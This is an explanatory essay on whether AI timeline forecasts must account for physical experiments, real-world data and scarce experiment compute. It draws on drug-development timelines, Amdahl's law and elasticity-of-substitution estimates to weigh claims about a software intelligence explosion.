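# Whether AI timeline forecasts must account for real-world experiments and data collection

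## What the forecasts date and what research needs

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters pay particular attention to research because an AI that could do the work of scientists and engineers could help build its successors. Many of these forecasts treat research as thinking done on computers, such as having ideas, writing code and interpreting results. Critics reply that research also needs experiments and observations, and that faster thinking does not make cells divide or patients recover any sooner. Whether a forecast must account for the time experiments and observations take depends on which event it dates and what the research leading to that event requires.

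Research problems differ widely in how much real-world testing they need. If an AI proves a theorem in a formal language, a program can check every step as soon as the proof is written. But if it proposes a drug, chemists have to make the drug and researchers have to test it on cells, then animals, then patients before anyone knows whether it works.

Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs, and then to design the drug rentosertib against that target. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company took roughly 18 months to get from discovering the target to choosing a molecule for preclinical development. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives three to five years as the industry's norm, so the company saved roughly one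 and a half to three and a half years in this early stage of drug development.

Human trials come after that. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) durations for each phase: several months for phase 1, up to two years for phase 2, and one to four years for phase 3. A drug at the slow end of each range would spend more than six years in trials. Multiplying the FDA's pass rates for each phase gives a drug entering phase 1 about a one-in-sixteen chance of passing all three. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

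### What the milestones count

AI timeline forecasts estimate when a milestone will be reached, and the wording of the milestone determines how much real-world activity it covers. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, warns in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition Cotra quotes in another issue of the newsletter. It doesn't specify whether "most" has to include laboratory work, nursing or plumbing.

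The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, uses narrower milestones. Its Automated Coder is an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its Superhuman AI Researcher must also have research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In 2025, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined this second milestone as a system that could do the best human AI researcher's job, only faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) instead sets it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Both definitions concern research into AI software, which people do at computers.

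The broadest of the three project milestones is the Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The project's forecasting model uses a more exact criterion, that a TED-AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The definition covers cognitive but not manual work, so a TED-AI might plan an experiment superbly but have no means of doing the physical steps, such as pipetting.

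*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) forecasts when remote work will be fully automated, a milestone with nearly the same scope. It cites an estimate that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. The milestone therefore leaves out jobs that account for more than half of US wages, presumably including those of biologists who work at a laboratory bench.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May of that year, has the most exact wording of the group. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Respondents estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system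 exists. The definition excludes physical work twice, first by leaving out primarily physical occupations and then by leaving out physical tasks in the remaining ones. For example, it may cover the desk work of a chemist who spends most of the week at a desk, but not that chemist's hours at the bench.

Other milestones are defined to include physical work. "Self-sufficient AI", the concept Cotra defends in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, means AI joined to factories, mines, chip plants and the robots that operate them, so that it needs no human thought or labour. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates AI research from AI production, which covers everything involved in making and powering the chips, and grades each by what would happen if the people left. At "adequacy", the machines could still produce something, however slowly. At "parity", losing the people would hurt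 output less than losing the machines. At "supremacy", output would rise once the people had gone. AI could reach supremacy in AI research while human technicians still build every data centre.

### Three dates that are easy to confuse

AI "automating research" can refer to the day when AI does all the research that goes into better AI, or to the day when it does the research in every field, including biology and materials science. People sometimes mean the day when the results of that research, such as a cure or a better battery, are in use. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes roughly these distinctions, discussing an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion under separate headings.

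Experts disagree about how long AI would take to go from automating AI research to automating other fields. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Some participants thought it obvious that an AI very good at AI research would be good at most other things. Others thought it would fall far short in other fields until someone paid to gather data from each one and adapt the system to it.

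Toner and colleagues trace the dispute to two factors, sample efficiency and serial experimentation. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. Serial experimentation is necessary in many fields because even the best experts cannot find the answer by reasoning alone, and must use the result of one trial to design the next. An AI that learns from few examples and can run its trials in simulation or in automated laboratories might spread quickly from AI research to other fields. Without those advantages, AI companies would be highly automated for some time before the world outside them changed much.

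Putting research to use takes further time. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take very fast AI progress seriously, but they allow that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation take time. In their example, AI could speed up the design of both a virus and its vaccine, but the virus would then spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine, ship it and give it to one recipient at a time.

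Some of this delay arises outside laboratories. *What will be left for us to work on?*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, divides AI's path into use into four stages (capabilities, products, early adoption, adaptation) and illustrates them with software engineering, which needs no experiments on cells or patients. Models improved quickly, but programmers benefited only after companies built coding agents around them. Early users then had to learn that casual prompting was a poor way to write production software. A forecast of when new technology will be in use therefore has to account for people's habits and institutions as well as experiments.

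### One research project, step by step

Rentosertib's history shows what goes into a research project. The initial idea came from a predictive AI system, which used a knowledge graph (a map of recorded links among genes, biological pathways and diseases) to pick an enzyme called TNIK as a target. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the design stage then started from the known structure of one region of the enzyme, and the AI generated molecules that could bond to that region and fill the pocket behind it.

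Researchers then tested the compound in animals by mouth, by inhalation and on the skin, and afterwards in 78 healthy volunteers. A phase 2a trial in China enrolled 71 patients and split them evenly between a placebo and three dosing schedules. Treatment lasted up to twelve weeks, and faster thinking would not have shortened it.

The round ended with analysis, which showed that patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the smallest gain that matters to patients at about 80 millilitres. Each group had only about eighteen people, so the result justifies a larger trial more than it settles the question, and a larger trial requires another round of execution and waiting.

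Four inputs went into this work.

- **Cognitive labour** is the thinking: choosing the target, planning the trials, making sense of the lung measurements. People or AI can supply it.
- **Computing experiments** are tests that run wholly on computers, such as scoring a proposed molecule for fit before anyone makes it.
- **Physical experiments** are tests whose result depends on matter, living things or people. The animal studies and the trials were of this kind, and they account for most of the serial time, the time that has to pass in sequence however much work goes on in parallel.
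- **Real-world data** are records of events or work outside the data centre. Here they include the laboratory findings behind the knowledge graph. For an AI that is to take over the whole job, they would also include records of how good chemists and clinicians go about theirs.

Physical experiments and real-world data overlap, since the results of one trial can train the next AI. They enter a forecast at different points, though, because a shortage of real-world data delays the AI itself, while a physical experiment delays a particular project the AI would work on.

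An AI research project follows the same steps in different proportions. Suppose a researcher suspects that a new training method will make models learn faster. To test this, the researcher trains one small model with the new method and another without it. Toner and colleagues cite a small study that divides such work into forming hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying what others have done. Running an experiment takes more labour than just starting it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, lists monitoring runs, catching faults and getting large clusters of chips working again.

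AI researchers still have to wait, because experiment compute is scarce. This is the computing power a company spends on experiments, as opposed to final training runs or serving its users. Final training runs add a further wait, which can last three months or more according to Chan and colleagues. AI research involves few physical experiments if the term covers only software. Toner and colleagues also include the design and manufacture of better hardware, which requires factories and materials.

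### The software intelligence explosion

Because AI software research can go on almost entirely inside a data centre, some forecasters think it could lead to a software intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software, with little growth in hardware. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems take over more of the research, this larger and faster workforce builds better AI systems, and those systems enlarge the workforce again. Improved software can be used almost at once, whereas better chips usually have to wait years for factories. By their estimate, one leading company's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once expert-level AI takes no more computing power to run than today's AI. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues express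 the balance between these effects as a number, the returns to research effort. If it is above 1, each advance adds enough research capacity to bring the next one sooner, and if it is below 1, progress fades. This assumes that nothing else runs short, and Erdil doubts the explosion chiefly because experiment compute and real-world data would.

### When an input belongs in a forecast

A forecast can safely omit an input that could not have changed its answer. This suggests that it must include an input if plausible values of that input would move the milestone's forecast date.

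A forecast of when AI can do all the coding at an AI company (the Automated Coder) doesn't need to account for clinical trials, because their length doesn't affect that date. A forecast of when patients will take AI-designed drugs does, because a phase 3 trial can last from one to four years, and that range alone can move the date by three years.

The definition of a milestone does not by itself determine whether a forecast must account for real-world data collection. TED-AI excludes physical work but includes a top biologist's judgement about which experiment to do next. If an AI can acquire that judgement only from laboratory records that nobody has yet collected, the forecast must account for collecting them, even though the finished system need not do any laboratory work. The forecast can leave this out if textbooks and published papers are enough. People who agree on this test may still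 disagree about its result because they differ over which values are plausible.

How large a delay must be to matter depends on the precision of the forecast. Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so a single three-month training run is a substantial delay. The same three months are negligible against Erdil's median of about twenty years for remote work.

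## How one scarce input limits the gain from more thinking

An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person won't finish research projects a thousand times faster if part of each project is waiting for experiments. The speedup depends on how much of the project is waiting and on whether extra thinking can replace some of the experiments. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, covers the simpler case where it can't, and a formula from economics covers the case where it can.

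### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight for thinking and coding and two for waiting on an experiment. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times faster, the eight weeks shrink to 0.8 and the project takes 2.8 weeks, about 3.6 times faster than before. If AI does them a hundred times faster, the project takes 2.08 weeks, or 4.8 times faster. The experiment still takes two weeks, so the project's speed-up can never exceed 5.

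In general, let s be the share of the original time that AI cannot shorten, and k the factor by which it speeds up the rest. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If a share s of the work cannot be sped up and the rest runs k times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(s + (1 − s)/k), which approaches 1/s as k grows. Gene Amdahl presented this argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer. In an example from a James Madison University textbook, a program must run 20% of its steps in sequence. Four processors sharing the other 80% make the program 2.5 times faster, and a million would make it just under 5 times faster.

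The cap is low for products that people have to build and test. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, where new designs need prototypes, thousands of hours of physical tests and regulators' approval. Even a perfect AI would then make progress in aviation only about 1.4 times as fast. The figure is similar for drugs. If early-stage design takes four years and human trials take six, an AI that did the design work instantly would cut development from ten years to six, making it about 1.7 times as fast.

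Experiments are only part of s. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman adds legal agreements between universities, approvals to use protected genomic data, hiring, visas and peer review, all of which can take months.

Amdahl's law counts most against forecasts of very large speed-ups. In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, AI software eventually improves 2,000 times faster than it would with human researchers alone. Under Amdahl's law, this is possible only if the part AI cannot speed up is at most 0.05% of the work, or less than four and a half hours in a year. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) argues that AI research has too many different parts for AI to speed up nearly all of them.

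The forecast had already addressed this objection. Amdahl's law accounts for how long experiments take, but research also speeds up if each experiment is more informative. Suppose experiments take half of a team's time and AI cannot make them run faster. The law then caps the speed-up at 2. But if the AI also chose experiments that were three times as informative, the team would need only a third as many, and the cap would rise to 6.

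*Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* withdraws part of the earlier essay's argument, because AI 2027 defines its superhuman AI researcher so broadly that no slow human tasks remain. It still expresses doubt that such an AI could get around roughly fixed supplies of computing power and real-world data.

### The constant-elasticity formula

A team with plenty of thinking and few experiments will try to get more from each experiment, for example by planning it more carefully. Economists model such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity formula:

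Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, L is the amount of cognitive labour and K is the amount of experimentation. All three are measured relative to today, so each currently equals 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is how much a little more thinking helps at the start. For example, 1% more thinking raises the pace by about 0.5% if a is 0.5.

The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more thinking per experiment. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements.

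To find the ceiling, hold experiments at K = 1 and let thinking grow. With ρ = −0.2, the term L^ρ equals 1/L^0.2. It falls from 1 today to 0.63 with ten times the thinking, 0.25 with a thousand times and 0.06 with a million times. In the limit it disappears, and what remains is:

ceiling = (1 − a)^(1/ρ)

With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, this is 0.5^(−5) = 2^5 = 32, so no amount of thinking could make research more than 32 times faster without more experiments.

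In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett use σ = 0.7 to argue that a shortage of computing power for experiments would soon stop a software intelligence explosion. With this σ, ρ is about −0.43 and the ceiling is about 5. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets a ceiling of about 6. The table shows how the gain approaches the ceiling in each case, again with a = 0.5 and experiments fixed.

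| Thinking, relative to today | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling | none | 32 | 5.0 | 2 |

At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula takes the limiting form L^a × K^(1−a), which has no ceiling. If a is 0.5, each hundredfold increase in thinking multiplies the pace by ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this version for research in general. They give thinking a weight of 0.7 because labour makes up about 70% of US spending on research and development. With that weight, a hundred times more thinking gives about 25 times the research effort.

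As σ approaches 0, the ceiling approaches 1 and extra thinking adds almost nothing, just as extra wheels don't help a car factory that has run out of engines. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such scarce inputs weak links. For example, software is 2% of US output, so an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer, according to slides from Stanford GSB (2026).

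Amdahl's law is a special case of the formula. Setting ρ = −1 and K = 1 gives 1/((1 − a) + a/L), which is Amdahl's expression with s = 1 − a. Applying Amdahl's law to research therefore means assuming σ = 0.5.

### Where the numbers come from

The 0.7 is an estimate of how easily machines replace workers in US factories. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2014) built it up from data on individual plants, counting both substitution within each plant and shifts of business between plants. The published version, Oberfield and Raval (2021), gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 5. Jones and Tonetti also cite a meta-analysis that supports an average of 0.3, which would put the ceiling at only about 1.3.

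None of these figures come from measurements of researchers and experiments. Erdil and Barnett write that they know of no good estimate for AI research, and a later attempt to produce one gave conflicting results. The manufacturing figure is a reasonable starting guess, but it's weak evidence for any particular ceiling on the gain from more thinking.

The weight a deserves as much scrutiny as σ. At σ = 0.7, changing a from Davidson's 0.5 to MacAskill and Moorhouse's 0.7 raises the ceiling from 5 to about 17. Davidson chose 0.5 because AI companies seem eager for both more researchers and more computing power, and treats a as less important than σ.

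### What the formula hides

The formula holds σ constant no matter how far thinking outgrows experiments. According to Davidson, economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply cognitive labour by thousands or millions. In the table's first row, doubling the amount of thinking multiplies the pace by 1.33 if the ceiling is 2 and by 1.41 if there is no ceiling. Output is therefore almost the same in both cases over the range that economists can observe.

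Researchers can also change their methods to need fewer experiments. Davidson cites a hypothesis from the economist Charles Jones that σ is low in the short run, while firms are stuck with their existing methods, and rises to 1 in the long run as they invent methods suited to the inputs they have. For example, if a factory doubles its workers but not its equipment, it is crowded at first, but managers can reorganise it.

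History gives this some support. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, even with machines improving as fast as they did. The exact percentage is shaky because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate when each task was automated, a step they call heroic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a similar process in AI research, in which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as technology improves. Under Amdahl's law, cutting that share from 20% to 10% raises the maximum speedup from 5 times to 10 times. However, the model covers only the replacement of human thinking and doesn't address how far experiments would hold AI back.

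Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI might reorganise AI research within days or weeks, but Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a reason to doubt that methods could change so quickly. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, could later make this much faster. But developing those tools also takes research, and if that research needs slow experiments, the new methods will arrive slowly.

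The formula overstates how much research can speed up because it ignores the limits of serial time. It implies that doubling both thinking and experiments always doubles the pace of research, but twice as many clinics cannot finish a twelve-week course of treatment in six weeks. Many models partly correct for this by raising research effort to a power below 1, on the grounds that parallel teams duplicate each other's work. A power of 0.5 would lower a ceiling of 32 to about 5.7. Trammell objects that even these models allow arbitrarily fast progress, given enough researchers and equipment.

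It is also unclear why the ceiling should be so close to today's pace. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines an AI company whose researchers are fewer, slower and less able than real ones. It argues that if this would cripple the company, then many more, faster and better researchers should speed it up greatly, with a best guess of around twentyfold in one such case. The formula isn't symmetric in this way. At σ = 0.7, a hundredth of today's thinking makes research about 27 times slower, while a hundred times today's thinking makes it only 3.7 times faster. So the slow company could be crippled and the ceiling still be low, but only if AI companies today have about as much thinking as their experiments can use. That would be quite a coincidence, though companies do try to balance their spending on thinking and experiments.

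### A ceiling on speed and a ceiling on progress

Once research reaches its maximum speed, it continues at that speed, but more thinking no longer speeds it up. If the maximum is five times today's pace, research that would now take fifty years would take ten.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show this with an equation for the quality of AI algorithms, A. It improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where F is research effort from the constant-elasticity formula and λ (lambda) is the correction for duplicated work. The exponent φ (phi) is above 1 if each further percentage improvement is easier to find than the last, and below 1 if it is harder. If σ is below 1 and computing power is fixed, F levels off. Algorithms keep improving, but their growth becomes explosive only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible,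 because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce explosive growth without any help from AI. If φ is below 1, growth slows once F is near its ceiling.

### Why a ceiling of 3 differs from one of 30

With a = 0.5, the ceiling is 3 if σ is about 0.61 and 30 if σ is about 0.83. Economists could easily disagree by that much about σ in a sector they had studied for years, and in a forecast that disagreement would change the ceiling tenfold.

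AI 2027's takeoff forecast, which the AI Futures Project has since replaced with a newer model, shows how much the timeline depends on the size of the speed-up from AI. It estimated how long human researchers alone, with fixed hardware, would take to get from one milestone to the next. Its median was 4 years from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, assuming the coder wasn't already one. It gave 19 more years to reach an AI vastly better than any human at AI research, and another 95 to reach one vastly better at every cognitive task. These add up to 118 years, though summing medians gives only a rough total. AI 2027 forecast that the whole sequence would take about one year, with AI speeding up the work by growing factors. With a constant 30-fold speed-up, it would take about four years, and with a threefold speed-up, about 39. The first step alone would take seven weeks with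 the 30-fold speed-up and sixteen months with the threefold one.

The hardware would not stay fixed over 39 years. The ceiling rises in proportion to K, so a company with ten times the capacity for experiments would have a ceiling of 30 instead of 3. If the ceiling is low, the date depends mainly on how fast people can build chips or laboratories, and a forecast that leaves this out will be decades off. If the ceiling starts at 30, AI could get through most of the sequence with its original equipment.

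Milestones that come before AI has added much cognitive labour are less sensitive to the ceiling. With ten times today's cognitive labour, the gains in the table range only from 1.8 to 3.2, even though the ceilings range from 2 to unlimited.

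## Computing experiments in AI research

Research into AI software needs almost no physical experiments, but its computing experiments must share a limited number of chips. If AI greatly increased the amount of thinking at an AI company while the number of chips stayed the same, a shortage of compute for experiments might slow research much as clinical trials slow drug development.

Experiments seem to use most of the computing in AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments, which here include all training that did not feed directly into a public product. Automated researchers also run on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI coding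 inside the company had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to divide it between AI that thinks up experiments and the experiments themselves. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how any company does this.

### Why small tests can mislead

Researchers usually try an idea on a small model first, because small models take less computation to train. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements that went into the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a mass of text. The paper estimates how much computation the original researchers used for each improvement. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, a widely used AI chip. A quarter needed hardly any computation, because they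 made the same mathematics run faster and could be checked without training a whole model.

By these figures, a fixed supply of chips would be enough to develop many new ideas, but Barnett counted only the computing behind the first paper on each idea. His count leaves out failed attempts and most of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. Among improvements that needed significant computation, the amount required also grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the trends continue to 2028, the median improvement will need around 1,000 H100s, which is still well below what companies used to train leading models in 2025.

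A small test is useful only if its result carries over to large models. To judge this, researchers train a series of models of increasing size, plot performance against computing, and extend the line. In an early and influential attempt, Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted such lines to fairly small models. Their results implied that developers should increase model size faster than the amount of training data, but two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in step. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculate that the two recipes are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested. They also calculate that, at the amount of computing typical of notable models in 2023, Kaplan's recipe would have needed 3.7 times as much computing as Hoffmann's to reach the same performance.

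Gundlach and colleagues argue that most progress in language-model algorithms has depended on scale in this way. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain by replacing the modern components of a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with older ones. Most components accounted for a gain of less than a factor of two, and everything they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten in total.

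Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the computing typical of notable models in 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. That switch and the corrected recipe for data together account for 88% of the progress the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

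The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation, since Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their reconstruction also accounts for a total gain of only 3,360, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. *Algorithmic progress in language models* contradicts their finding, since it looked for the same effect in historical data and found it negligible. Gundlach and colleagues ran the more controlled comparison, but the historical data include much larger models.

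If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a fixed supply of chips would slow progress in two ways. Researchers could not benefit from methods that help only in training runs too large for their chips, and they might never notice such methods, because the gains look small in small tests. Some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better. A company whose stock of chips stopped growing today could still test ideas at today's full scale, but only a few times a year.

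### How long training runs take

Final training runs also take serial time, and can last three months or more. If they take that long and each generation of AI has to finish training before it can help design the next, a company gets at most four generations a year, however fast its AI does the design work.

Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the delay from long training runs. A company can keep improving one model through post-training, the further training that follows the main run, instead of starting again each time. It can also use more efficient algorithms to shorten the run. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a company needs only one month on the same chips to match a model that took three months to train. But companies have an incentive to keep the run at three months and train a better model instead. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much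 long runs would slow progress.

Most experiments are much shorter than that, and a company can run many at once. But running them in parallel doesn't help when the result of one experiment determines what the next should be.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace experiment compute with cognitive labour. They assembled 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of renting chips and the amount of compute used in research.

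Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. The more easily a company can use computing in place of staff, the more computing per employee it will buy when computing becomes relatively cheaper. If companies minimise their costs, the constant-elasticity formula implies:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

Here K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of computing. The slope of the line is σ.

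In the baseline version, Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ is 2.58, so if wages double relative to the price of computing, companies use about six times as much computing per employee. An estimate above 1 implies that computing and labour are substitutes and that there is no ceiling on the gain from more thinking.

The frontier-scale version differs only in assuming that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, so K has to grow with those models just to keep that number constant. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

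The answer reverses because, relative to wages, the price of an experiment moved in the opposite direction from the price of computing. As computing became much cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their research money on it, which looks like substitution towards the cheaper input. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment close to their size became more expensive. If such experiments are the relevant input, companies spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

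Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. They consider the data for the baseline somewhat better, but point out that if the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate.

The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly numbers, so they assumed that every company used one third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. The two figures may define research differently, and using the wrong ratio would change σ only if the true ratio varied over the years.

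This problem affects the frontier-scale estimate most. If research compute is always one third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments is constant by assumption. The estimate therefore depends entirely on how staff numbers changed with prices and training compute, and includes no information about how many experiments anyone ran.

The baseline estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. Because that is just below 1, it brings back a ceiling, although with equal weights on thinking and experiments the ceiling would be more than 300 times today's pace. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. The most useful result is that the answer depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models, which Gundlach and colleagues examined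 experimentally.

### Davidson's objections

Before these estimates appeared, Tom Davidson argued in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that computing was probably less of a bottleneck than figures from manufacturing suggest. Some of his objections concern the formula itself, such as the danger of extrapolating it far beyond the data, and others are specific to AI research.

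Economists measure what happens when a business gets more workers, but AI could also provide smarter and faster ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to guess how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a sixfold gain is above the ceiling of about 5 implied by an elasticity of 0.7, even though it assumes only human levels of ability.

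AI research needs experiments, and better algorithms let researchers run more of them on the same chips. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on such models.

A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those that can be run. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did.

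This is a strong reply to the frontier-scale estimate, but it has a gap. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of what looked like progress in algorithms came from applying the same few advances in ever larger training runs. With a fixed number of chips, the runs would stop growing and that part of the progress would stop too.

Davidson also argues that AI companies have several routes to better AI and need only one that isn't limited by computing power. They might extrapolate from small experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or improve the software that lets a finished model use tools. He finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. He therefore estimates an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1.

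At those values, Davidson says, a fixed supply of chips makes little difference until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That understates the effect, because with a thousand times today's cognitive labour, the formula gives only a tenfold gain at 0.83 and a 32-fold gain at 1. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) in under a year without more hardware.

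Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, have since described the evidence on computing as mixed. They accept that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone is not possible if the computing that experiments need grows in proportion to the largest training runs. They are unsure whether it does. Researchers may learn little about much larger models from small experiments, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small ones and might get better at it.

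### Whether progress would feed on itself

A fixed supply of experiments could stop AI progress from accelerating even without imposing a ceiling. Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research effort. These returns must exceed 1 for AI progress to keep accelerating once AI does all the research. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns stayed at that level and nothing else ran short, AI progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half.

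These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1, one of them to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting authors on published papers, which may leave out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. The data also come from years when computing grew rapidly, and some of the progress may have come from that growth. Chan and colleagues say this would make the returns look higher than they would be with a fixed stock of chips.

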